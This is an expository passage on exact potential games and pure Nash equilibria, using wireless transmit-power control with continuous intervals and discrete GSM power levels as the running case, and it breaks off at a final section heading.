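# Exact potential games: pure Nash equilibria on continuous and finite strategy sets, with power control as the case

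## Games, pure equilibria and the choice of transmit power

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which several parties each make a choice and the outcome for each depends on all the choices. An exact potential game is a game with a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly the amount a player gains or loses whenever that player alone changes its choice. Engineers have used such games to study radio transmitters that share a channel and set their own power. The theory is simplest when a transmitter may use any power between zero and some maximum. Radios in service choose from a list of levels, and part of the theory fails in that case.

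### Players, strategies and equilibria

A game in strategic form consists of players $1,\dots,n$, a set $S_i$ of strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player. The payoff function gives a number for every strategy profile $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, which contains one strategy for each player. The profile is often written $(s_i,s_{-i})$, where $s_{-i}$ is the strategies of all players except $i$. Each player acts without knowing what the others have done. Nachbar (2023) points out in *Game Theory Basics I* that the payoffs already encode what a player would choose, so maximising them is not a further assumption about behaviour. A player can be a person or a device, such as a phone whose software adjusts its power to maximise some number.

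A best response is a player's best strategy against given strategies of the others: $s_i$ is a best response to $s_{-i}$ if $u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\ge u_i(s_i',s_{-i})$ for every $s_i'$ in $S_i$. A profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest is a pure Nash equilibrium. From such a profile no player gains by changing alone. (Without an adjective, "equilibrium" means a pure one from here on.)

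At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but all the players may gain by changing together. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Nachbar includes among his examples, two players each choose C or D. Both get 4 if both choose C, and both get 1 if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. D is the better reply to either choice, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer (C, C).

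### Matching pennies

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 (rows) wins if the sides match, and player 2 (columns) wins if they differ. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In each of the four cells the loser could gain 2 by turning its coin over, so none of the four is an equilibrium.

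The usual remedy is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure (definite) strategies, and players compare expected payoffs. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Player 1 expects $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. Unless $q=\tfrac12$, one of these is larger and player 1 shows that side for certain. Player 2's best reply is then also pure, which leaves one of the four pure strategy pairs, and none of those is an equilibrium. At $q=\tfrac12$ player 1 is indifferent, and the same calculation applies to player 2. So in the only mixed Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability $\tfrac12$.

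That every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium is the theorem Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games*. His proof is short. Take any mixed profile. For each player and each of its pure strategies, work out how much the player would gain by switching to that strategy, and count a loss as zero. Add these gains to the probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. This rule turns every mixed profile into another, and does so continuously, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem supplies a profile that the rule leaves unchanged. (Brouwer's theorem concerns continuous maps of a solid, ball-like region into itself: every such map leaves some point in place.)

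At that profile, no player can gain by switching strategies. Each player uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the player's average, so its gain counts as zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the rescaling would reduce the probability of this one and so change the profile.

The argument depends on probabilities that can vary continuously, and it does not guarantee that the fixed point is a pure strategy profile. Matching pennies can also be turned into a game on an interval, in which the players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, player 1 receives $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and player 2 receives the negative of that. These are the expected payoffs of the coin game when $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of heads, but here the numbers themselves are the strategies, so $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is a pure equilibrium. If the players can choose only 0 or 1, the game is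 the one in the table above, which has no pure equilibrium. If they can also choose ½, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium again. Restricting a game on an interval to a finite list of values can therefore remove a pure equilibrium, depending on which values are in the list.

### Transmit power as a strategy

Now take several transmitters that use the same radio channel at the same time, each trying to reach its own receiver. Every receiver picks up the signal meant for it, the signals meant for others, and some noise. What it can decode depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR. For link $i$ this is

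$$\gamma_i(p)=\frac{p_i\,g_{ii}}{\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\,g_{ij}+n_i}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the power that transmitter $j$ sends out, in watts. The gain $g_{ij}$ is the fraction of that power that reaches receiver $i$, which distance and obstacles reduce. The noise $n_i$ is the power receiver $i$ would register if every transmitter were silent, and comes largely from heat. The sum is the interference, the total power that reaches receiver $i$ from the other transmitters. *Power Control in Wireless Cellular Networks*, a survey by Chiang, Hande and colleagues (2007), uses this model. Some systems add a constant factor in the numerator, the processing gain, which reflects how well the receiver can separate its own signal from the rest.

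Transmitter $i$'s power is in the numerator of its own SINR and in the denominator of all the others. Doubling it doubles the transmitter's own SINR and lowers that of every other transmitter whose receiver picks up the signal. If all the transmitters double their power together, their SINRs hardly rise when interference outweighs the noise, because the interference doubles too.

The formula defines a game only once each transmitter has a payoff. If that payoff were simply the transmitter's SINR, or a data rate that rises with it, full power would always be the best response, and the only equilibrium would have every transmitter at full power. Most models therefore penalize power use. According to Chiang and colleagues, the usual payoffs are a utility minus a penalty for power, or throughput divided by power.

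*Understanding Game Theory via Wireless Power Control* (Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise, 2015) gives a two-player example with only two power levels. Each transmitter is either silent or sends at power $p$. A successful transmission adds $t$ to the transmitter's payoff, and sending subtracts $c$, which is much smaller than $t$. The gains are all equal, and $p is only just enough to get through the noise when the other transmitter is silent, so both transmissions fail if both players send.

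| | Silent | Send at $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 0, 0 | 0, $t-c$ |
| Send at $p$ | $t-c$, 0 | $-c$, $-c$ |

This game has two pure equilibria, each with one transmitter sending and the other silent. If one transmitter is much farther from both receivers than the other, only one equilibrium remains, in which the far transmitter is silent.

Bacci and his co-authors then let the transmitters use any power from 0 to $p$. Their numerical example has one equilibrium, with powers of 2.99 and 1.97 times the noise power. Both transmitters get through, each with an SINR of about 4.5 and roughly 80% of the full data rate. The payoff also changed, from success minus cost to data delivered per joule, so the difference can't be credited to the interval. In the equal-gains game with the old payoff, letting power vary over the whole interval gives the same two equilibria as before, because a transmitter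 can only succeed at full power against a silent rival, so no intermediate power is ever a best response. Finding the effect of restricting power to a finite list requires holding the payoffs fixed and changing only the strategy sets.

### Intervals in theory, lists in radios

Theorists mostly take power from an interval because the mathematics is easier. They can differentiate the payoff, set the derivative to zero and often get the best response as a formula. Nachbar likewise calls the continuum version of Cournot's economic model of two competing firms easier to analyse in many respects, though a finite version is possible. In the continuum version, each firm picks a quantity between 0 and 1. With unit cost $c$, a firm's best response to a rival's quantity $q$ is $(1-c-q)/2$ when $q \le 1-c$, and solving the two firms' equations gives an equilibrium quantity of $(1-c)/3$ each.

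A game also has a pure equilibrium if each strategy set is a closed, bounded interval, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own choice, which means that it never falls and then rises again as that choice increases. The interval version of matching pennies meets these conditions, but the version with two sides of a coin does not, because there is nothing between heads and tails. An equilibrium may not exist if the interval isn't closed. In Nachbar's example, a player names a number below 1 and wins a billion dollars with that probability. There is always a larger number below 1, so the player has no best response and the game has no equilibrium.

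Optimisation has a similar divide, and Chiang and colleagues call convexity "the watershed between easy and hard optimization problems". In a convex problem, any local optimum is also global and can be found efficiently. A set of numbers is convex only if it contains every number between any two of its members, which a list of separate power levels does not. Chiang and colleagues name discrete power levels as one of three common reasons a power control problem is not convex, along with choosing a base station and deciding who transmits when.

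Engineers know that modelling the available power levels as an interval is an idealisation. *Green Power Control in Cognitive Wireless Networks* (2013) follows earlier work in assuming continuous power levels, acknowledges that "this assumption is not always suited", and does not study the discrete case.

The motivating examples come from the mobile networks of the 1990s. Engineers state transmit power in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt, so $x$ dBm is $10^{x/10}$ milliwatts and each extra 10 dB multiplies the power by ten. In GSM, the second-generation digital standard, the base station commands a phone to use one of a numbered set of power levels. For the bands around 900 MHz, 3GPP's *Transmitter characteristics* specifies fifteen levels for an ordinary 2-watt handset, from 33 dBm (2 watts) at level 5 down to 5 dBm (about 3 milliwatts) at level 19, in steps of 2 dB. Stronger classes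 of phone can go up to 39 dBm. These levels are nominal. In normal conditions a phone may be off by 3 dB over most of this range and by 5 dB at the four lowest-power levels, provided that the actual outputs keep their order and neighbouring ones are between 0.5 and 3.5 dB apart. In IS-95, the American standard that brought code-division multiple access (many phones transmitting in one band at once) into commercial use, the base station commanded each phone 800 times a second to move its power up or down by a nominal 1 dB. Steps of 0.5 dB were later added as an option.

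Lists of this kind exist because of hardware. *Energy-Efficient Power Control for Contention-Based Synchronization in OFDMA Systems* (Bacci, Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2013) reports that levels evenly spaced in decibels simplify the radio's front end and make its power amplifier more efficient. The number of levels is one plus the range divided by the step, both in decibels, so GSM has fifteen, and steps of 0.5 dB over the same range would need 57. Levels spaced this way are very uneven in watts. GSM's lowest step, from 5 to 7 dBm, adds about 2 milliwatts, and its highest, from 31 to 33 dBm, adds about 740.

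Some recent papers still restrict transmit power to a finite list of levels, though they build the lists differently. *Digital-Twin-Referenced Belief-Guided Q-Learning for Jammer Identification and Beam-Power Control* (2026) gives each transmitter only four levels, 15, 20, 25 and 30 dBm. *Heterogeneous Resource Allocation for Ensuring End-to-End Quality of Service* (2025) spaces its levels evenly in watts, starting from zero, so a transmitter can choose to stay silent. A list in decibels can include zero power only as a special entry.

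Another common approach is to solve the game on the interval and then round the solution to an available power level. *Approximating Nash Equilibrium Uniqueness of Power Control In Practical WSNs* (2015) did this in 1 dB steps for a network of small battery-powered sensors. In simulation, the share of packets received differed by 3% between the continuous and rounded versions. This is reassuring for that network, but rounding can go wrong in others.

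Bacci and colleagues' 2013 paper analyses the game on the list itself. The players are terminals trying to join a network, and each wants the best chance of detection per unit of energy. The paper considers only pure strategies, since randomised powers are awkward to implement. On an interval of powers, the game has at most one equilibrium, and in the paper's setting it has one for up to eight terminals. On the list, an equilibrium still exists under the same limit, but there may be others. Of these equilibria, the one with the lowest powers has the highest total payoff. Averaged over 20,000 simulated networks, it did about as well as the continuous equilibrium for up to six terminals and better beyond that. The loss of uniqueness was therefore harmless, at least if the terminals settle on the equilibrium with the lowest powers.

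In that game, replacing the interval of powers with a finite list preserved the existence of a pure equilibrium but not its uniqueness. The example doesn't show whether the same happens in other games. We need to know what guarantees that a game has a pure equilibrium, and which guarantees for an interval of powers still hold for a finite list. For exact potential games, both questions can be stated in terms of one function.

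## What an exact potential is and how to test for one

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined that function in *Potential Games* (1996). Take a function $P$ that gives one number for every strategy profile. It is an exact potential of a game if, for every player $i$, all strategies $s_{-i}$ of the others and any two strategies $s_i$ and $s_i'$ of player $i$,

$$u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})=P(s_i',s_{-i})-P(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

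The left side is what player $i$ gains by switching from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ while nobody else moves. The right side is the change in $P$, and the same $P$ has to work for every player. The equation covers only moves by one player. If two players switch at once, the change in $P$ need not match what either of them gains.

One of Monderer and Shapley's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. The third number in each cell is the potential.

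| | D | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1, 1 (P = 4) | 9, 0 (P = 3) |
| C | 0, 9 (P = 3) | 6, 6 (P = 0) |

Four pairs of cells differ in one player's choice, so there are four equations to check.

| Move | Mover's payoff | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 from C to D, player 2 at D | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Player 1 from C to D, player 2 at C | 6 to 9 | 0 to 3 |
| Player 2 from C to D, player 1 at D | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
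| Player 2 from C to D, player 1 at C | 6 to 9 | 0 to 3 |

Both columns rise by 1, 3, 1 and 3, and the reverse moves flip the signs. The potential is highest at (D, D), which is the equilibrium and the cell where the players' total payoff is lowest. A potential measures each player's incentive to deviate alone, so it can rank profiles differently from the players' total payoff.

### What the potential leaves open

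If $P$ is an exact potential, then so is $P+10$, because adding a constant doesn't change any differences. Any two exact potentials $P$ and $Q$ of the same game differ only by a constant. Suppose the players switch one at a time from their strategies in any profile $z$ to their strategies in any other profile $y$. Each switch changes both $P$ and $Q$ by the switching player's gain in payoff, so $P-Q$ has the same value at $y$ as at $z$.

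The same route gives a formula. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, write it for players who minimise costs. With payoffs it reads

$$P(y)-P(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[u_i(y_1,\dots,y_i,z_{i+1},\dots,z_n)-u_i(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},z_i,\dots,z_n)\big].$$

Each bracket is one player's gain at the moment it switches. The payoffs need not be continuous, let alone differentiable.

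There is another way to state the definition, which is often easier to use. A game has an exact potential $P$ exactly when every payoff has the form

$$u_i(s)=P(s)+W_i(s_{-i}),$$

where $W_i$ depends only on what the other players do. In one direction, subtract $P$ from $u_i$. When player $i$ moves alone, both change by the same amount, so the difference stays put and player $i$ has no influence on it. In the other direction, $W_i$ cancels whenever player $i$ compares two of its own strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, $W_i$ is −3 if the opponent plays D and 6 if the opponent plays C. Player 1's payoff of 9 is a potential of 3 plus the 6 that comes from facing a cooperator.

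*Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises potential games through the two parts of this sum. One is a coordination game, in which all players receive the same payoff. The other is a dummy game, in which nobody's own choice affects their own payoff. (A transmitter whose payoff is the logarithm of its SINR fits the pattern directly, because $\log\gamma_i$ is $\log p_i$ plus a term that only the other transmitters' powers affect.)

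Exact potential games are rare among all games. A game with $n$ players and $m$ strategies each has $n\,m^n$ payoffs. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, derives from the sum above that the potential games form a subspace of dimension $m^n+n\,m^{n-1}-1$. For two players with two strategies each, that is 7 out of 8, so a single equation separates the games with a potential from the rest. For two GSM phones with fifteen power levels each, it is 254 out of 450, which leaves 196 equations. Payoffs drawn at random would practically never satisfy them, so a game with an exact potential usually has one for some structural reason.

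### Going round in four steps

To use the defining equation as a test, one already needs a candidate for $P$. Monderer and Shapley also found a test that uses only the payoffs. Pick two players $i$ and $j$ and hold everyone else fixed. Let $i$ move from $x$ to $x'$, then $j$ from $y$ to $y'$, then $i$ back to $x$, then $j$ back to $y$. The game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains on every such round trip sum to zero:

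$$[u_i(x',y)-u_i(x,y)]+[u_j(x',y')-u_j(x',y)]+[u_i(x,y')-u_i(x',y')]+[u_j(x,y)-u_j(x,y')]=0.$$

The condition is necessary because, if a potential $P$ exists, each gain equals a change in $P$. After four steps $P$ is back at its starting value, so the gains sum to zero.

To prove the converse, we construct $P$. Fix a starting profile $r$ and let $P(s)$ be the sum of the movers' gains along a path from $r$ to $s$ in which one player moves at a time. $P$ is well defined only if all paths from $r$ to $s$ give the same sum. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proves that they do by swapping neighbouring moves. If $i$ moves and then $j$ moves, the opposite order leads to the same profile, and the four-step condition makes the two sums equal. Repeated swaps bring all of player 1's moves to the front, then all of player 2's, and so on.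 Player 1's gains then add up to the difference between its payoffs at its last and first strategies, because the intermediate payoffs cancel. The same is true for the other players, so the sum depends only on $r$ and $s$. $P$ is an exact potential because extending a path by one move of player $i$ adds exactly player $i$'s gain.

Luckraz states the result for finite games, but every path in the argument has finitely many steps, so it works for intervals as well.

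In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from (C, C), the gains are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which sum to zero. The gains also sum to zero in the game between two transmitters that either stay silent or send at full power. Starting from silence, they are $t-c$, $-c$, $c$ and $c-t$. Matching pennies fails the test because, starting from two heads with player 2 moving first, each of the four moves turns a loss into a win and gains 2, for a sum of 8.

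For two players, Sandholm gives an equivalent test in matrix form. We subtract the row and column averages from each entry in a player's payoff table, then add back the average of the whole table. The remainder is the part of the payoff that depends on the two choices in combination. The game has an exact potential if and only if this remainder is the same for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players' remainders are −½ at (C, C) and (D, D) and ½ in the other two cells, so the game has an exact potential. In matching pennies, the averages are all zero, so the remainders are the payoff tables themselves. One table is the negative of the other, so the game has no exact potential.

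The number of round trips grows quickly. Two phones with fifteen levels each have 105 pairs of levels per phone, which makes 105 × 105 = 11,025 round trips. Sandholm cites an unpublished result by Hino (2009) that it is enough to check round trips between neighbouring strategies, of which there are 14 × 14 = 196 here. This works because a large rectangle in the table of profiles consists of small ones. When we add up the round trips of the small rectangles, each inner edge occurs twice in opposite directions and cancels, which leaves the trip around the large rectangle.

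One can also build a candidate potential by summing gains along a chosen set of paths, then check the moves those paths did not use. The check is essential because the sums give a function for any game, even one with no exact potential, such as matching pennies. Sandholm finds the running time similar for a small number of players, but this method must store the candidate, which has one entry for every profile.

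### Matching cross-derivatives

Suppose now that each strategy set is an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Then the test takes a form that one can often check on paper: the game has an exact potential if and only if, for every two players $i$ and $j$ and at every profile,

$$\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}=\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}.$$

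In words, a small increase in $j$'s strategy changes $i$'s marginal payoff by as much as a small increase in $i$'s strategy changes $j$'s.

This follows from the four-step test. The sum of gains around a rectangle of profiles, in the order used above, equals

$$\int_{y}^{y'}\!\!\int_{x}^{x'}\left(\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}-\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\right)ds_i\,ds_j .$$

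If the cross-derivatives agree everywhere, the integral is zero on every rectangle. If they differ at some point, then by continuity the difference keeps its sign on a small rectangle nearby, and the sum around that rectangle is nonzero. Luckraz therefore describes the four-step condition as the discrete analogue of equal mixed partial derivatives.

Matching pennies on the interval $[0,1]$, with payoffs $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and its negative, has cross-derivatives 4 and −4. Because these differ, the game has no exact potential, although it has a pure equilibrium at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In many games, an exact potential is sufficient for a pure equilibrium to exist, but it is not necessary.

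Arefizadeh and colleagues extend the test to players whose strategies are vectors, such as a transmitter that sets a separate power on each of several channels. For each pair of players, every component of one player's vector must pass the test against every component of the other's. They require the set of all strategy profiles to be convex.

### Linear Cournot competition

Cournot's firms choose quantities $q_1,\dots,q_n$, and the market price falls as total output $Q$ rises. Let the price be $a-bQ$ and let firm $i$ have costs $c_i(q_i)$, with no cost at zero output. Its profit is

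$$u_i=q_i(a-bQ)-c_i(q_i).$$

Differentiating with respect to $q_i$ and then $q_j$ gives $-b$ for every pair of firms, so there is an exact potential.

To find it for two firms, start with both at zero output and set $P=0$ there. Firm 1 raises its output to $q_1$ and gains $aq_1-bq_1^2-c_1(q_1)$. Firm 2 then raises its output to $q_2$, facing a price that firm 1 has already lowered, and gains $aq_2-bq_1q_2-bq_2^2-c_2(q_2)$. The potential is the sum:

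$$P(q_1,q_2)=a(q_1+q_2)-b(q_1^2+q_2^2)-b\,q_1q_2-c_1(q_1)-c_2(q_2).$$

If firm 2 moved first, the term $-b\,q_1q_2$ would appear in firm 1's gain, and the total would be the same. With more than two firms, there is one such term for each pair.

This is close to the firms' joint profit, except that joint profit counts the interaction twice, as $-2b\,q_1q_2$, and the potential counts it once because each firm ignores the harm it does to the other. With $a=b=1$ and a unit cost of $c$ for both firms, $P$ is highest when each produces $(1-c)/3$, the equilibrium quantity from the continuum model, whereas joint profit is highest when each produces $(1-c)/4$.

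The Cournot game has an exact potential if and only if demand is linear, as Yildiz (2024) shows in lecture slides also titled *Potential Games*. For a general price $\Pi(Q)$, the cross-derivative of firm $i$'s profit is $\Pi'(Q)+q_i\Pi''(Q)$, which is the same for two firms with different outputs only if $\Pi''(Q)=0$.

The price also has to be linear over all the quantities that the firms can choose. Suppose production is free and the price is $1-Q$, but stays at zero when total output $Q$ exceeds 1. The cross-derivatives still agree on either side of the kink. Now suppose firm 1 moves from 0.2 to 0.8, firm 2 moves from 0.1 to 0.5, firm 1 moves back, and then firm 2 moves back. Their gains are −0.06, −0.01, 0.06 and −0.08, which sum to −0.09. They would sum to zero if the game had an exact potential, so it has none. The cross-derivative test requires payoffs that are smooth everywhere, so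 payoffs with a kink need the four-step version of the test.

### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal had found a large class of games with an exact potential in 1973, well before Monderer and Shapley gave the general definition. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of facilities from a common pool, such as the roads that make up a route. Each user of facility $r$ receives $c_r(k)$ when $k$ players use it, and a player's payoff is the sum over the facilities in its set. Writing $k_r(s)$ for the number of users of $r$ at profile $s$, Rosenthal's potential is

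$$P(s)=\sum_r\sum_{l=1}^{k_r(s)}c_r(l).$$

For each facility, this adds up the payoffs the users would get if they arrived one at a time and each user's payoff were set by the number present on arrival.

For instance, three drivers each choose between a bridge, which takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a ring road, which always takes 25 minutes. Each driver's payoff is minus their travel time in minutes.

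| Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by ring road | Total minutes, all drivers | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 25 | 75 | −75 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 60 | −60 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 65 | −55 |
| 3 | 30 | – | 90 | −60 |

With one driver on the bridge, a second driver who switches to it cuts their trip from 25 minutes to 20, and the potential rises by 5. A third driver who switched would go from 25 minutes to 30, and the potential would fall by 5. The potential is highest with two drivers on the bridge, and at that point nobody wants to switch. The drivers' total travel time would be lower with only one on the bridge.

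The formula gives an exact potential because a player's move changes it by the same amount as that player's payoff. A player who leaves a facility with $k$ users removes the last term in that facility's sum, $c_r(k)$, which is what the player was receiving from it. A player who joins a facility with $k$ users adds $c_r(k+1)$, which is what the player will receive from it. A facility in both the player's old and new sets keeps the same number of users. The payoffs $c_r$ can rise or fall with the number of users.

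However, all users of a facility must receive the same payoff from it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, lets payoffs differ between players, but each player chooses only one facility, and their payoff never increases when more players choose it. These games still have pure equilibria, but in general they have no exact potential.

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. This means one can rename each player's strategies as sets of facilities without changing any payoffs. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof.

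Each payoff splits into $P(s)+W_i(s_{-i})$, and the common part $P$ can be written as a congestion game with one facility for each profile $t$. Player $i$'s strategy $s_i$ includes the facility for $t$ if $s_i=t_i$, so all $n$ players use that facility only when they play $t$. The facility gives each of them a payoff of $P(t)$ in that case and nothing when it has fewer users.

The other part has one facility for each player $i$ and each combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and any other player $j$ uses it except when playing $t_j$, so player $i$ is alone on it exactly when the others play $t_{-i}$. The facility gives a payoff of $W_i(t_{-i})$ to a single user and zero to each of two or more users. Player $i$'s payoffs from both parts then sum to $P(s)+W_i(s_{-i})$, as required.

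The facilities in this construction are bookkeeping devices, so the theorem does not mean that every exact potential game involves sharing something scarce in any ordinary sense. Two phones with fifteen power levels each would need 225 facilities of the common kind and 30 of the other.

### Weaker kinds of potential

Some games fail both tests and still have a function that does part of the job. Four versions are in common use.

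- A weighted potential satisfies the defining equation up to a fixed positive factor for each player, so that $i$'s gain is $w_i$ times the change in $P$. It gives up the common unit of measurement.
- An ordinal potential rises exactly when the player who moves gains. It gives up the size of the gain and keeps the sign.
- A generalised ordinal potential rises whenever the mover gains, but it may also rise or fall when the mover's payoff stays the same. It gives up the information about ties.
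- A best-response potential has, for every combination of the others' strategies, the same maximisers over player $i$'s strategies as $u_i$ does. It gives up everything about moves between strategies that are not best responses.

Yildiz shows that changing a single payoff can leave a game without an exact potential. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 5 at (C, C) and 1 at (D, D), while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The number of defectors is an exact potential for this game. If player 2's payoff at (D, D) rises from 1 to 2, switching to D is still always profitable, so the number of defectors remains an ordinal potential. But the gains from successive switches around the table now sum to 1 instead of 0, so the game has no exact potential.

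The Cournot game with curved demand is a more useful example. If all firms have the same unit cost $c$, the function $q_1q_2\cdots q_n(\Pi(Q)-c)$ is an ordinal potential as long as every quantity is positive. It equals firm $i$'s profit multiplied by the outputs of the other firms, which firm $i$ cannot change. Nocke and Schutz (2025) observe in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials* that such games have an exact potential after taking logarithms of the payoffs, which turns the product into a sum. When the transformation is known, the cross-derivative test can be used again, on the transformed payoffs.

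An improvement path is a sequence of strategy profiles in which one player at a time changes strategy and gains by it. A finite game has a generalised ordinal potential if and only if every improvement path ends, which means that none returns to an earlier profile. Milchtaich notes that if they all end, one such potential is the number of profiles from which an improvement path leads to a given profile, because this number rises with every profitable move.

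His player-specific congestion games can fail the condition. Suppose player 1 most prefers being alone at facility 1, then using facility 2 (shared or not), then facility 3, and least prefers sharing facility 1. Player 2 has the same preferences with facilities 1 and 2 swapped. Start with player 1 at facility 3 and player 2 at facility 2. Player 1 moves to 2, player 2 to 3, player 1 to 1, player 2 to 1, player 1 to 3, and player 2 back to 2. Each move benefits the player who makes it, yet the players end where they began, so no function of their choices can increase at every step.

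Best-response potentials come from Voorneveld (2000), and exact potential games are a proper subset of the games that have one. Dragone, Lambertini and Palestini, in *A Class of Best-Response Potential Games*, consider firms with profits $(a-bs_i-\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}s_j)^k\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is firm $i$'s output and $k$ sets the curvature of demand. As long as the bracket can be positive, firm $i$'s best response solves the linear equation $a-(k+1)bs_i-\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}s_j=0$. That is also the condition for maximising, over $s_i$, the quadratic function

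$$a\sum_i s_i-\frac{(k+1)b}{2}\sum_i s_i^2-\gamma\sum_{i<j}s_is_j,$$

so this function is a best-response potential there, even for values of $k$ at which the profits themselves have no exact potential.

Weighted potentials have a cross-derivative test like the one for exact potentials, since dividing each payoff by its weight gives a game with an exact potential. Nobody has found such a test for ordinal potentials. *Ordinal potentials in smooth games* (Ewerhart, 2020) derives conditions that a smooth game must meet to have an ordinal potential. For instance, at any equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, each pair of players must be either strategic complements (more from one makes the other want to do more) or strategic substitutes (more from one makes the other want to do less). Nocke and Schutz point out that these conditions are not sufficient and that checking them requires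 knowing an equilibrium.

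## Why a maximum of the potential is a pure equilibrium

If a game has an exact potential $P$, replacing every player's payoff with $P$ gives a game with the same equilibria. By the definition of the potential, a player who changes strategy alone gains the same amount in both games. So if no player can gain this way in one game, no player can in the other.

Now let $s^*$ be a profile at which $P$ is highest. No change of profile raises $P$, so no change by a single player does, and $s^*$ is an equilibrium. A finite game always has such a profile because a finite list of numbers has a largest one. For two GSM phones with fifteen levels each, $P$ takes at most 225 values, and any pair of levels with the largest value is an equilibrium. So every finite game with an exact potential has a pure equilibrium. (This gives a second reason why matching pennies has no exact potential.)

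For a generalised ordinal potential, the first step holds in only one direction, as Voorneveld (1996) shows in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*. Every equilibrium of the game where each player's payoff is $P$ is an equilibrium of the original game, so a maximiser of $P$ is still an equilibrium, but the original game may have others. For instance, if every payoff in the original game is zero, every profile is an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential.

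### When the potential has no maximum

With infinitely many strategies, $P$ may have no highest value. Suppose two transmitters each receive the logarithm of their SINR and can use any power above zero and below 1 watt. Then $\log p_1+\log p_2$ is an exact potential. It approaches zero as both powers approach 1 watt, but never reaches it. The game has no equilibrium because, as in Nachbar's game of naming a number below 1, a player can always gain by going slightly higher. If 1 watt is also allowed, the potential is highest when both transmitters use it, and that is an equilibrium.

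Monderer and Shapley proved that a game with an exact potential has a pure equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded) and the payoffs are continuous. By the path formula from the previous section, $P(y)-P(z)$ is a sum of payoff differences. With $z$ fixed, these differences are continuous in $y$, so $P$ is continuous and therefore has a maximum on the compact set of strategy profiles.

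Neither condition can simply be dropped. If a single player picks $x$ from the closed interval $[0,1]$ and receives $x$ for $x<1$ but $0$ for $x=1$, the payoff is discontinuous and has no maximum. In one of Voorneveld's examples, a single player picks any positive number $x$ and receives $-1/x$, which rises with $x$ and has no maximum. The *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) states the existence theorem for "every potential game", with no condition on the strategy sets, which these examples show is too broad.

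Exact potential games with bounded payoffs still have approximate equilibria. If all payoffs lie between two fixed numbers, $P$ is bounded too, by the path formula. For any $\varepsilon>0$, some profile therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the least upper bound of $P$. No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing alone from that profile, because the gain equals the rise in $P$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. This argument only needs $P$ to be bounded above. In the game between two transmitters, the potential falls without limit as a power approaches zero, but if both use at least 0.991 watts, neither can gain more than 0.01.

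If the potential has no upper bound, a game may not have even approximate equilibria. Voorneveld repeats an example by Norde and Tijs in which two players each name a positive whole number and receive their own number minus the other's. The sum of the numbers is an exact potential, and either player can always gain as much as they like by naming a larger number.

That example needs two players with infinite strategy sets. Voorneveld proves that if at most one player has an infinite set, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every target payoff $k$ there is a profile at which each player either can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating or receives at least $k$. If the one infinite set is also compact and that player's payoff is continuous in its own choice, the game has an exact equilibrium. This covers, for example, a game in which one transmitter can adjust its power freely and the others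 choose from finite lists of power levels.

Yamamoto (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks*, states the existence theorem for ordinal potentials on compact sets too, citing Monderer and Shapley, who proved it for exact ones. The proof above does not carry over. In Voorneveld's counterexample, two players choose $x$ and $y$ from $[0,1]$ and receive

$$u_1=\frac{xy^6}{(x^2+y^2)^3},\qquad u_2=\frac{x^6y}{(x^2+y^2)^3},$$

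with both payoffs zero at $(0,0)$. The payoffs are continuous, and the game has an ordinal potential. Start at $(1,1)$ and let player 1 halve $x$, then player 2 halve $y$, and so on. Every move benefits the player who makes it, so every ordinal potential rises along the whole endless path. Voorneveld shows that each profile off the path has a lower potential than some profile on it, so no ordinal potential of this game has a maximum. The game does have an equilibrium, at $(0,0)$, where a move by one player leaves that player's payoff at zero. So the example rules out the proof by maximisation, but it doesn't contradict Yamamoto's theorem.

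### Improving one player at a time

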